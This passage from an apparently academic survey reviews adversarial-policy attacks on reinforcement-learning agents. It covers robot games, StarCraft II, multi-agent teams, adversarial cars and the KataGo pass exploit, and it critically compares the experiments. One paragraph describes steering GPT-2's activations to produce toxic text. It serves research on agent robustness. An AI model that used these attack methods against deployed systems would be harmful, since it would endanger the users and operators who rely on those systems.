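This is roughly what happened in Sumo Ants, where the basic attack had failed. Guo and colleagues' adversary also won few matches, but it avoided defeat in about 88% of them by jumping to the ground, since a fall without contact counted as a draw here. The jump exploited a weakness in the rules rather than confusing the victim, because hiding the adversary from the victim made almost no difference. Even a perfect opponent might have been unable to stop it.

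The largest improvement came in StarCraft II, where the new adversary won 98% of games and the basic attack won 31%. Part of this gap reflects the weakness of the basic attack, which did worse than an ordinary opponent that won about 53% of games against the same victim. The new adversary may also have won more by playing well than by exploiting a special weakness in the victim. When the victim could not see its opponent, it still lost 76% of its games to the new adversary but only 2% to the basic one. This suggests that most of the new adversary's wins did not depend on misleading the victim, though the evidence is weak because a player that cannot see its opponent is at a disadvantage anyway.

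The robot games are closer to zero-sum, and the gains there were smaller. The new adversary won 74% of You Shall Not Pass matches, compared with 52% for the basic attack, and 47% of Sumo Humans matches, compared with 35%. In Kick and Defend, the victim avoided defeat in 14% of matches, compared with 45% against the basic attack.

### Predicting the victim's next move

Bui and colleagues kept the reward $r^\alpha - r^\nu$ and gave the adversary a forecast of the victim's next action. The forecast comes from an imitator, a network trained to behave like the victim through adversarial imitation. A second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to tell the victim's moves from the imitator's, while the imitator learns to produce moves that $D$ classifies as the victim's. At each step the imitator predicts the victim's action $\tilde a_\nu$ from the current state $s$, and the adversary's policy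 $\pi_\alpha(a_\alpha \mid s, \tilde a_\nu)$ takes both the state and the prediction as input.

Imitation usually starts from a fixed set of recordings, but here the recordings keep changing because the adversary improves during training and brings the victim into new situations. Bui and colleagues prove that an imitator trained alongside one adversary performs almost as well alongside another if the two adversaries' policies are close, so the imitator should stabilize once the adversary does.

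They also tried an imitator that is meant to be a stronger player than the victim. Its reward at each step is

$$\log D(s, a_\nu) - r^\alpha(s)$$

which pays it for moves that pass as the victim's and charges it when the adversary does well. In Kick and Defend, this raised the adversary's win rate from 85% to 89%, and in You Shall Not Pass from 58% to 67%. It made no real difference in the two Sumo games. The improvement is a little surprising, since the adversary still faced the real victim and the stronger imitator had an incentive to depart from the victim's behaviour. An accurate forecast may not be the only thing that the adversary gets from its imitator.

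Bui and colleagues compared the attacks over 1,000 matches per pairing. The last column uses the stronger imitator.

| Game | Normal opponent wins | Basic attack wins | Guo and colleagues' attack wins | Imitation attack wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

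The clearest gain over Guo and colleagues' attack is in Sumo Humans, where the adversary kneels on both knees and dodges. Much of this gain comes from turning draws into wins. The older attack avoids defeat in 77% of matches and the newer one in 87%. In Sumo Ants, both newer attacks give up wins for draws. They avoid defeat in about 80% of matches, compared with 56% for a normal opponent.

To test whether their adversary relied on the forecast, Bui and colleagues blanked out the part of its observation that describes the victim. In Sumo Humans it still won 66% of matches, while Guo and colleagues' adversary won 1%. Bui and colleagues' adversary still received forecasts from an imitator that could see the victim, so the result is good evidence that it relied on them. The Kick and Defend results are less convincing because all five win rates are identical to the ones without blanking, which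 is very unlikely over 1,000 matches each and looks like a copying error.

This attack requires the attacker to see the victim's actions and rewards and the states in which it acted. An attacker with gray-box access wouldn't need the imitator, since the victim's network would give the probabilities of its next action.

### Reading the victim's network

Casper and colleagues gave their adversaries the real thing. Their attack leaves the adversary's reward alone and changes only its input. At each step, the policy $\pi_\alpha(a_\alpha \mid s_t, m_t)$ receives the state and a vector $m_t$ read from the victim. In the fullest version,

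$$m_t = V_\nu(s_t) \oplus \pi_\nu(s_t) \oplus \ell_\nu(s_t)$$

where $\oplus$ joins the parts end to end. Each part has its own purpose. The action probabilities $\pi_\nu$ reveal the near future. The value estimate $V_\nu$ should help the adversary learn its own value function, because in a competitive game one is roughly the negative of the other. The activations $\ell_\nu$ of the last hidden layer contain whatever the victim has extracted from the state in order to choose its move.

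White-box attacks on image classifiers are simpler because the attacker can follow the gradient from the network's output back to the pixels. In a game, no such gradient runs from the final reward back to the adversary's actions, so a white-box adversary still has to learn by trial and error, though with better information.

In the simulated football game, each agent controls a team of eleven. It earns 1 point for a goal, loses 1 for conceding one, and earns 0.1 for each tenth of the pitch that it advances the ball. Casper and colleagues trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, first against a scripted player and then against another learned agent. They report net points per game, so the results can't be compared directly with the win rates from the robot games. The evidence for an advantage over black-box training was strongest for the two kinds of adversary that saw the activations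 (p-values of 0.00002 or less) and weaker for the kind that did not (about 0.006). Because the experiment used 20 victims, its result is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one network than any result from You Shall Not Pass.

White-box access sped up training tenfold for Casper and colleagues but did not help Wu and colleagues, perhaps because they used it differently. Wu and colleagues used the victim's network only to replace $F$, which was apparently accurate enough already. Casper and colleagues passed the victim's activations straight to the adversary, and these contain information that a prediction of the next action does not. The games also differ, so this explanation is only a guess.

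White-box access helped less in Casper and colleagues' other experiments. In one, a learned policy altered the activations of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to make it produce toxic text. Policies with access to the activations learned faster, but the black-box policies had caught up after 150,000 steps. This attack tampers with the victim directly, so it is not an adversarial policy in the sense used here. In another experiment, training a simulated running robot against white-box adversaries made it no more robust than training it against black-box ones.

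### Exploration rewards and rewards written by a language model

All these attacks still depend on the adversary finding a winning behaviour by chance. *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies* and *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* address this by adding rewards for exploration. Such rewards typically encourage an agent to reach situations it has rarely seen, even if it does not win from them. This seems well suited to adversarial policies, since a reward for winning can't guide the adversary towards an unusual winning style until the adversary has tried it.

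*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead has a language model, GPT-4o, write a more detailed reward. GPT-4o receives a description of the game and of every number in the observation, and returns four candidate reward functions as code. The attacker briefly trains an adversary with each one. A second copy of GPT-4o reads the training statistics and picks the best candidate, which becomes the starting point for the next four. The search ends after four rounds.

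The winning reward for Sumo Humans is mainly a score $\Phi$ for the position, with the adversary paid for improving it:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s), \qquad \Phi = 0.7(1-w)\,\Phi_{\text{stand}} + (0.3 + 0.7w)\,\Phi_{\text{combat}}$$

Here $w$ is the adversary's win rate so far. An adversary that never wins gets 70% of its score for keeping its balance. Once it wins half its matches, 65% of the score comes from combat, such as closing in on the opponent and tilting it over. Smaller terms reward winning, penalise wasted energy and, much as in Guo and colleagues' attack, subtract a fraction of the victim's reward.

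The reward functions that *Policy Disruption* publishes for the robot games encourage behaviour that would help against any opponent, although the paper describes them as tailored to the victim's vulnerabilities. They reward a blocker for standing tall and staying in the runner's path, and penalise a goalkeeper for dropping too low. The victim influences the rewards only through selection, because the second model favours whichever reward leads to more wins against it. These adversaries may therefore win partly by playing well, whereas the original ones won while lying on the floor.

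The second half of the method looks for critical states, where a mistake by the victim is most costly. A separate policy $\pi_M$ learns when to replace the victim's action with a random one. It aims to reduce the victim's reward as much as possible by intervening in only 20 to 40 states. In Sumo Humans, the victim failed in 65% of matches without interference, 68% with random actions at random moments, and 88% with random actions at the chosen moments. The adversary then trains further with the reward

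$$R + 0.3\,(\Delta A - \Delta O)\,(1 - \pi_M)$$

where $R$ is the reward that the language model wrote, and $\Delta A$ and $\Delta O$ are the predicted changes in the victim's action and observation. This is Wu and colleagues' idea with a different weight. They push the victim off course when it is paying attention to the adversary, and *Policy Disruption* does so when an error would hurt most, since $1 - \pi_M$ is 1 in critical states and 0 elsewhere.

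The full method won 65% of matches in Sumo Humans, 85% in You Shall Not Pass and 91% in Kick and Defend, compared with 37%, 51% and 68% for the basic attack. In three highway driving tasks, where the adversary is a car trying to spoil the victim's merge or exit, success rates rose from 27–33% to 54–60%. A car can spoil a merge by blocking the gap, so some of these successes may not come from bad driving by the victim. Most of the improvement came from the new reward. Training on critical states added 3 to 8 percentage points to whichever attack it followed.

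In practice, the attack in *Policy Disruption* requires a copy of the victim that the attacker can run and interfere with, although the paper calls the attack black-box. The attacker must override the victim's actions during training to find the critical states. The instructions to the language model also allow the reward function to run the victim's policy on altered observations, though the published functions do not do this.

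### Comparing the results

| Attack | What the attacker needs besides matches | What the adversary learns from | Result compared with the basic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The victim's observations and actions | Its own reward, plus a reward for changing the victim's action when the victim attends to it | You Shall Not Pass: about 60% against 50%. Pong: 100% against 90% |
| Guo and colleagues | The victim's rewards | Its own reward minus the victim's | You Shall Not Pass: 74% against 52%. StarCraft II: 98% against 31% |
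| Bui and colleagues | The victim's rewards, states and actions | The same difference, with a forecast of the victim's action as extra input | You Shall Not Pass: 67% against 56%. Sumo Humans: 72% against 22% |
| Casper and colleagues | The victim's network | Its own reward, with the victim's activations as extra input | Football: equal score after a tenth of the training |
| *Policy Disruption* | A copy of the victim that it can run and override | A reward written by a language model, plus a reward for changing the victim's action in critical states | You Shall Not Pass: 85% against 51%. Sumo Humans: 65% against 37% |

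The last column is not a sound basis for ranking the attacks, because results for the same attack vary between papers. In You Shall Not Pass, the basic attack won 86% of matches in Gleave and colleagues' original experiment but only 50 to 56% in the four later papers that repeated it. This game should be the easiest to compare, since it has only one released runner. None of the newer attacks in the table beat the original 86%.

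Much of this discrepancy probably comes from how the researchers reported their runs. Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five adversaries, while Wu and colleagues averaged eight runs and attribute the lower figure to the sensitivity of reinforcement learning to its random starting point. If so, a better objective may mainly bring the result of a typical run closer to that of the best run. That would help an attacker who can train only one or two adversaries much more than one who can train many and keep the best.

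In the other games, the victims seem to differ. Normal goalkeepers won at least 80% of games in the original Kick and Defend experiments, but the normal opponent in Bui and colleagues' version won 28%, although they describe their settings as the same. They may have attacked a different kicker or had the adversary play the other side. In Sumo Humans, the basic attack originally won between 45% and 88% of games, depending on the wrestler, while later papers each report one overall win rate, between 22% and 37%.

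The amount of training also varies. Wu and colleagues trained for 20 million steps in You Shall Not Pass, Bui and colleagues for about 35 million, and Casper and colleagues for 50 million. *Policy Disruption* trains 16 preliminary adversaries, four in each of four rounds, before the final one. A fairer test would also give the basic attack 17 runs and report the best.

Guo and colleagues' objective has the best support because two unrelated groups also compared it with the basic attack. In You Shall Not Pass, it raised the win rate by 22 percentage points in Guo and colleagues' tests, 12 in Bui and colleagues' and 23 in *Policy Disruption*. In Sumo Humans, the gains were 12, 14 and 14 points respectively. Neither of the other two groups tested Wu and colleagues' attack, so only Wu and colleagues' own experiments support its ten-point advantage over the basic attack.

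## Attacks in settings with more than two agents

In settings with more than two agents, such as a drone swarm or road traffic, the victim is usually a whole team, and the attack succeeds if the team fails at its shared task. The adversary can be a member of the team, an opponent, or a bystander with no part in the team's task.

The attacker can treat all the other agents as part of the environment if their policies stay fixed, just as it can with a single victim. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves this for any number of adversaries, victims and third parties. The result also covers chain reactions, such as when the adversary's move makes one car brake and the braking makes the next car swerve. Both responses follow from fixed policies, so the adversary can learn to trigger them without working out which car reacted to which.

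An adversarial policy is harder to learn against several victims than against one. Causing one victim to make a mistake doesn't always help the adversary, because the victim's teammates may make up for it. Each agent also often sees only part of the environment. If the attacker controls several adversaries, they have to learn to act together, which calls for a multi-agent algorithm.

### A compromised team member

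*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the attacker control of one member of a trained team. An attacker might get this position by hijacking a robot or by joining a system that accepts outside participants. The other members are the victims, and their policies stay fixed. While training the adversarial policy in a simulator, the attacker sees the full state and every agent's actions, but not the victims' networks or rewards. Once deployed, the controlled agent acts only on its own observations.

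The basic attack would reward the adversary only for the team's failure. Li and colleagues add a reward for influencing each teammate's next action $a_i'$. A common measure of influence is the mutual information between that action and the adversary's current one:

$$I(a_\alpha; a_i') = H(a_i' \mid s, a_\nu) - H(a_i' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

Here $a_\nu$ stands for the teammates' current actions, and $H$ is entropy, which is high when an action is hard to predict. The difference measures how much easier the teammate's next action is to predict once we know what the adversary did. Li and colleagues object that this measure captures influence in both directions. Because the victims' policies are fixed and the adversary's is not, the adversary may be able to raise it most easily by fitting in with its teammates. Li and colleagues therefore keep only the first term, which averages over the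 adversary's possible actions.

The remaining term does not strictly measure influence, because a teammate that acted at random regardless of the adversary would score highest. The experiments are a better reason to drop the second term. Adversaries that maximised the full mutual information often did worse than the basic attack, and their results got worse as the attacker gave this reward more weight.

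An unpredictable teammate is not necessarily a harmful one, so Li and colleagues then replace unpredictability with a specific target action $a_i^\tau$ for each teammate. A network $p_\phi$ learns from recorded games to predict the teammates' next actions. The adversary's full reward is

$$r_\alpha + \lambda \sum_i d\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a_\alpha \sim \pi_\alpha}\big[p_\phi(a_i' \mid s, \tilde a_\alpha, a_\nu)\big],\; a_i^\tau\Big)$$

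where $r_\alpha$ is the reward for the team's failure, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added reward, and $d$ is higher when the prediction is closer to the target. In games with a fixed list of actions, $d$ is −0.6 if the predicted probability of the target action is 0.7, and −0.2 if it is 0.9.

Another learning agent, the "targeted adversarial oracle", picks the targets. It sees the full state and receives $r_\alpha$, so it learns which combinations of mistakes lead to defeat. It can affect the game only through the adversary, so it gains nothing from picking targets that the adversary cannot bring about. Once deployed, the adversary acts without the oracle.

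Li and colleagues tested the attack in six StarCraft II battles and in six tasks where each agent controls some of the joints of one simulated robot. Over five training runs per task, it did better in 10 of the 12 tasks than four other attacks, including the basic attack and those of Wu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues. In a battle of ten marines against eleven, the adversary's teammates split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, and they spread their fire over many enemies instead of killing them one by one.

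The attack also worked on ten small physical robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. The adversary's reward was the distance between all the robots. Li and colleagues ran each attack ten times. Under the other attacks, the adversary drove away and the victims gathered as usual, but the new attack led one victim to join the adversary instead of the majority.

### Misled, or one member short?

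When one member of a team turns hostile, the team also loses that member's help. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning* raises this objection to Li and colleagues' experiments, which do not establish whether the victims failed because the adversary influenced them or because they were missing an ally. The paper adds that making one member act at random could be enough to increase a team's failure rate greatly, but gives no figures.

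The objection is serious. Ten marines facing eleven are already outnumbered, and if the adversary stands still, nine have to fight eleven. In the simulated robots, a joint controlled by the adversary can slow the whole body whatever the other joints do. In the gathering task, the score includes the adversary's own distance from the others, so the adversary can do well just by driving away.

Li and colleagues compare their attack only with other attacks. This rules out part of the objection, because every attack deprives the team of the same member, so that loss alone cannot explain why one attack does more damage than another. But the additional damage could still come from more effective sabotage, such as getting in the way. The clearest evidence that the adversary misled anyone is that one robot joined it when it could have gone to the others. In that case, the adversary misled only one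 of its nine teammates.

Separating the two explanations takes further controls:

| Control | What the team's result measures |
|---|---|
| The member does nothing | The loss of its work |
| The member acts at random | The loss of its work, plus the effect of aimless behaviour |
| The member is absent, and the others retrain as a smaller team | How well the others could do without it |
| The adversary acts as usual, but its teammates cannot see it | The damage it does without misleading them by what they see |

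If the team does about as badly with an idle or random member as with the adversary, there is little reason to think the adversary misled anyone. If it does much worse with the adversary, hiding the adversary from its teammates helps to tell deception from sabotage. Gleave and colleagues used this kind of control when they hid the adversary from the simulated runner. Hiding a teammate can itself harm a team that relies on seeing where everyone is, so the experimenter should also hide an ordinary teammate and compare the results.

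A related test is already common in research on robust teams, according to *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In this test, each member takes a random action instead of its chosen one with a probability of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. In a team of ten, a probability of 0.1 gives an average of one random action per step, the same as if one member always acted at random. But the errors are spread over the whole team, so the test doesn't show how the others cope when one member stops contributing.

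### An opponent that sees only part of the environment

An adversary on the opposing side avoids the lost-member problem because the victims' team keeps all its members. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) attack a team in this way, using adversaries that have a restricted view. In their main game, Predator-prey, the victims are predators that chase faster prey around obstacles, and the attacker controls the prey. The predators see everything, while the prey may lose sight of predators at random or beyond a certain distance. In a second game, World Communication, agents can also hide in a forest.

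Ma and colleagues train a separate policy for each number of victims an adversary can currently see, because an adversary that sees three victims needs to act differently from one that sees none. In a game where the adversaries are prey and the victims are three predators, each prey has four policies and switches between them as predators come into view or disappear.

The difficulty is that some cases are rare. If a prey sees each of three predators independently with probability $\mu$, it sees exactly $k$ of them with probability

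$$\binom{3}{k}\mu^k(1-\mu)^{3-k}$$

With $\mu = 0.75$, it sees all three 42% of the time and none only 1.6% of the time, so the policy for seeing none gets very little practice. Ma and colleagues' remedy is to copy experience between cases. If case $k$ makes up a share $OR_k$ of the experience, they copy a step recorded in case $\hat k$ into case $k$ with probability

$$\begin{cases}(\lambda - OR_k + \sigma)^{|\hat k - k|/\sqrt{n}} & \text{if } OR_k \le \lambda\\[2pt] \sigma^{|\hat k - k|/\sqrt{n}} & \text{if } OR_k > \lambda\end{cases}$$

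The result is limited to the range 0 to 1. Here $n$ is the number of cases, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their shares, and $\lambda$ is set to 0.5. In one measurement, the shares for seeing zero, one, two and three predators were 0.04, 0.08, 0.24 and 0.65. A step in which the prey saw one predator would then have about an 84% chance of also counting as practice for seeing none, while a step in which it saw none would have only a 12% chance of counting as practice for seeing all three. The attacker also tests the policies regularly and keeps the best version of each.

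Two prey against three predators gave these results:

| Prey's policy | Predator-prey, short range of sight: episodes with a catch | Collisions per episode | World Communication: episodes with a catch | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed rule | 94% | 13.5 | 84% | 10.0 |
| Self-play | 94% | 14.3 | 70% | 4.5 |
| Basic attack | 73% | 6.2 | 72% | 3.8 |
| Separate policies only | 77% | 6.3 | 84% | 6.6 |
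| Full method | 56% | 3.1 | 49% | 1.4 |

Splitting the game without copying experience worked worse than not splitting it, so the copying step is important. Training the adversaries took about 2.4% as long as training the victims.

It is less clear that the prey win by misleading the predators. They run at top speed in different directions to the edge of the map and stay there, dodging predators and obstacles. The attack works even when the prey cannot see any predators. In one set of runs, predators made a catch in 64% of episodes against blind prey and in 63% against prey with a full view. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that an adversary can find an effective policy just by maximising its reward. A simpler explanation is that running away works well for prey that are faster than the predators, wherever the predators are.

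Another of their experiments suggests that the prey had nevertheless adapted to these particular predators. Against predators that follow simple rules, the adversarial prey avoided capture no better than rule-following prey did. When the rule-following predators could see only a short distance, they caught the adversarial prey in 28% of episodes and the rule-following prey in 23%. Ma and colleagues think prey that always move at top speed run into predators more often. The adversarial policy therefore beats well-trained predators but is not better at evading predators in general. Much of its success may still come from speed, and Ma and colleagues tested it in only two games.

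### A neutral bystander

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning* gives the attacker the weakest position of the three. In StarCraft II, its adversaries are extra units that cannot directly harm the victims, who fight an army controlled by the game.

The attacker can't see the victims' rewards, so it has to construct its own reward from the ways the victims can fail, which the paper calls failure paths. The two main ones are damage to the victims and delay to their task. The attacker sets a weight $W_j$ for each path by hand, and the adversary's reward is $\sum_j W_j R_j$, where $R_j$ is the reward for path $j$.

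Measuring damage and delay at every step would require a view of the whole environment. The attacker instead trains a recurrent network $M$ to estimate the reward from what the adversaries can see. It needs to learn only the outcome of the victims' task at the end of each episode. This outcome gives a total reward $R_{GT}$, which is zero if the victims succeed and large if they fail. The network learns to divide the total among the $l$ steps of the episode by minimising

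$$\Big(R_{GT} - \sum_{t=1}^{l} M(o_t)\Big)^2$$

where $o_t$ is what the adversaries observe. Situations that tend to occur in episodes the victims lose therefore receive a higher estimated reward, and the adversaries get feedback before the episode ends.

Several adversaries learn together through QMIX, an algorithm that estimates a value for each agent's actions and combines the estimates into a value for the group. The group's value never falls when an individual value rises. Each adversary can therefore choose the action with its own highest value, and together these choices maximize the group's value.

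| Setting | Victims' success rate without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

The estimated reward also made training faster. With two adversaries in the battle of eight marines, the attack needed 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million with a conventional adversarial reward. More adversaries did more damage, and the attack was easier to train when the victims' task was harder, since even slight interference may make a team that barely wins lose.

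The bystanders are not members of the victims' team, which avoids the confound that the paper identifies in Li and colleagues' work. They could still win by obstruction, since a unit can delay an attack by blocking a path, without misleading the victims. The victims had trained among third-party units that moved at random, so the presence of bystanders alone should not have defeated them, but those units did not deliberately stand where they would be most obstructive. Hiding the bystanders from the victims' observations would be a better test, although the victims might then bump into bystanders they could not see.

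### Another car as the adversary

Obstruction is a particular problem in driving, where a victim can fail by arriving late as well as by crashing. A slow car ahead can make even a perfect driver late if there is no room to pass.

The first experiments with an adversarial car aimed for collisions. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, the preprint of their 2019 article, trained one in the racing simulator TORCS. Its reward at each step was

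$$R_t = 200\,\eta - d$$

where $\eta$ is 1 if it has hit the victim and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the distance between the two cars. They also describe rewards for making the victim hit something else, or for using its avoidance manoeuvres to push it off its route, but tested only direct collisions.

Behzadan and Munir compared two victims, a driver trained by reinforcement learning and one that uses model-predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the car. Over 100 runs, the adversary needed an average of 51 seconds to hit the learned driver and 22 seconds to hit the model-predictive one. It also took longer to train against the learned driver, 890 episodes compared with 470. They conclude that the learned driver was more resilient to direct collisions. However, the adversary ended up with a higher total reward against the learned driver, so the learned driver did worse by that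 measure.

These figures compare the two drivers but do not show whether either made a mistake. Behzadan and Munir discuss inevitable collision states, in which the vehicle will crash whatever it does, and train the adversary to cause them. A car surrounded by traffic may be unable to avoid another that is trying to ram it.

Ma and colleagues offer a useful way to think about this. They divide the most damage an adversary can do into a part that comes from the victim's policy and a part that comes from the environment and its rules. To isolate the victim's part for a given adversary, we can compare the victim's result with the best result any driver could get against that adversary:

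$$\max_{\pi}\, v_\nu(\pi, \pi_\alpha) - v_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$$

If the victim crashes in 70% of encounters and the best possible driver would crash in 60%, only 10 percentage points reflect the victim's mistakes. Nobody can compute exactly how the best possible driver would act in a realistic simulator, so researchers use simpler tests of whether a crash was avoidable.

One option is to restrict the adversary. *ARC* (2021) trains an adversarial car to make the car behind run into it. It limits the adversary's actions and states so that the car behind can prevent every collision. Any crash is then the fault of the car behind, but these limits exclude attacks from the side or in heavy traffic.

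Another approach is to label each crash afterwards. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts objects into a car's path instead of training an adversary, but its test would also suit adversarial cars. It counts a collision as unavoidable if braking along the original path, at up to 8 m/s², could not have prevented it. Unavoidable cases occurred only when the object was half a second's travel ahead, where they made up 22% of samples in one dataset and 28% in another. This makes sense because a car braking at 8 m/s² can stop within that distance only if it was going slower than 8 m/s (about 29 km/h). The test ignores steering, so a driver might have avoided some of these collisions by swerving.

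Separating avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones can change which driver looks worse. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) generates dangerous scenarios with a language model rather than a trained opponent, and estimates which of the resulting collisions were avoidable. In one set-up, a learned controller averaged about 62 avoidable collisions per 100 scenarios, compared with about 37 for the built-in autopilot of the CARLA simulator. But these were 84% of the learned controller's collisions and 40% of the autopilot's, which implies that the autopilot crashed more often overall, with roughly 92 collisions per 100 scenarios to the learned controller's 74.

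## Attacking agents that search ahead: the Go experiments

Unlike the simulated robots, the Go program KataGo searches ahead before choosing a move. Wang and colleagues chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, normally cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

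A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for every stone of its colour on the board and for every empty intersection in an area that touches only its own stones. An empty area that touches both colours scores for neither player. White receives 6.5 extra points because it moves second.

At the end of a game, the board usually still holds some stones that cannot avoid capture. Human players agree that these stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go, leave them on the board, so a player who wants the points must capture them before passing. Wang and colleagues used a version of these rules that removes only stones trapped inside a group that an algorithm can prove is uncapturable.

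### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, follows the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. KataGo's neural network takes in the board, the preceding moves and the rules in force. It outputs a probability for each possible next move, called the policy, and an estimate of the probability of winning, called the value.

KataGo then uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations. The search starts from the current position and follows moves down a tree until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined. It evaluates that position with the network and adds it to the tree, which counts as one visit. At a position $x$ where KataGo is to move, the search follows the move $c$ with the largest value of

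$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(x)-1}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far after that move, $\hat\pi$ is the policy's probability for it, $N$ is the number of visits, and $\alpha$ is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search reverses the signs and follows the move that looks worst for KataGo. When the visits run out, KataGo picks a move, strongly favouring those it visited most.

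The second term draws the search towards neglected moves, but it can take many visits to reach a move with a low policy probability. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, and the best move has a policy probability of 0.001 and an initial value 0.2 below that of KataGo's preferred move. The best move's second term reaches 0.2 only when $\sqrt{N(x)-1}$ is 200, which takes about 40,000 visits. The search can therefore run for thousands of visits without correcting the network's mistake.

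During training, KataGo plays against itself using this search. The policy learns to predict the moves the search selects, and the value output learns to predict the winner. Other outputs, such as a prediction of who will own each point, let the network learn more from each game.

Wang and colleagues mainly attacked the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating in 2022. They estimate that without search it plays at the level of a weak professional, and that it becomes superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they put it more than 600 Elo points above the best human player, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games. These estimates chain together results between different programs and assume that the rating differences can be added.

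### Training an adversary against a program that searches

The attack copies much of KataGo's training procedure but replaces self-play with victim-play, in which the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learns only from positions from its own turns, because the aim is to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary also searches before each move, but ordinary tree search would work badly here. It assumes that the opponent will find good replies, so it would reject any trap that a good reply defeats. Wang and colleagues' adversarial search keeps the usual rule on the adversary's turns and asks the victim's network for a move on the victim's turns:

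$$a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid x)$$

If KataGo's policy gives the saving reply a probability of 2%, the search follows that reply about once in 50 times, so the trap looks attractive. The search excludes positions where it is the victim's turn from its averages and visit counts, unless the game ends there. This makes sense because the adversary's value network did not train on such positions.

Wang and colleagues call this the sampling variant. It models KataGo almost exactly when KataGo plays without search. The small error arises because KataGo averages its policy over rotated and reflected copies of the board. Another version reproduces this averaging, but simulating the victim then takes up to eight times as much computation. When KataGo does search, the sampling variant models it as weaker than it is.

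The recursive variant fixes this by running the victim's own search every time the victim is to move, which takes far more computation. An adversary that uses 600 visits against a victim that uses 4,096 could need about 2.5 million visits per move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with the sampling variant and kept the recursive one for selected tests.

The adversary's network starts with random weights. The researchers assumed gray-box access, which ruled out copying KataGo's weights, and they hoped a random start would lead to unusual strategies instead of a slightly better Go player. But a random network loses almost every game against KataGo, so the result alone gives it little to learn from. The additional outputs help because even a lost game shows who ended up owning each point.

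A curriculum makes the start of training easier. KataGo's developer publishes networks from throughout KataGo's training, so the adversary can begin against an old, weak one. When the adversary wins more than half its games, it moves on to a later network. Once it can beat the newest one, the curriculum increases the victim's search. The longest curriculum had 28 stages, from an early network without search to the newest one with 131,072 visits, and required a 75% win rate for most of the stages with search.

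The adversary's own network is much smaller than the victim's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40. Evaluating a position with it takes about a fiftieth as much computation.

### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against KataGo without search and won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Its training would take about 20 days on a single V100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. That is 0.13% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimate for KataGo's training.

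This adversary secures one corner and scatters stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. KataGo could capture these stones but passes instead. The adversary then also passes, which ends the game. KataGo gets no points for the empty areas that contain enemy stones, and the adversary wins with the points from its corner. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it did not pass.

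Even simple programs could exploit the weakness. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to a program that played random legal moves and passed whenever that would win. Against the newest network, a program that played random moves near the edge still won about 45% of its games as White. These programs usually won because of the 6.5 extra points White receives, while the trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

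A small amount of search was enough to stop the attack. The adversary won 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits per move. The recursive variant raised this to 88%, but it won only 8% at 16 visits, and the adversary could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more. This is probably because passing can end the game within two moves, so the search reaches the finished game and uses its actual score instead of the network's estimate.

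Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that the attack depends on an unusual scoring rule. Players normally capture the dead stones before applying Tromp-Taylor scoring, and KataGo would have won under a realistic judgment of the final board. They were responding to the first version of the Go paper, which contained only the pass attack.

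Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on the rules it lost under and received them as an input. The rules varied from game to game in training, but this ruleset was at least as common as any other. KataGo's developer estimated that it made up a few percent of training games, or 10 or 20% if one ignores rule differences that should not matter here. Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's optional settings for human-style play, one of which makes it more likely to pass when the game seems decided.

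The reply convincingly shows that KataGo made a mistake by its own objective, but the objection is right that we learn little from it. KataGo misjudged when it was safe to pass, in a position that any human opponent would have conceded.

To see whether KataGo had other weaknesses, Wang and colleagues patched it by hand so that it cannot pass until its only remaining legal moves are inside its own provably safe territory. The pass adversary lost every game against the patched program. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, as the patched program won about 46% of games against the original both without search and at 2,048 visits.

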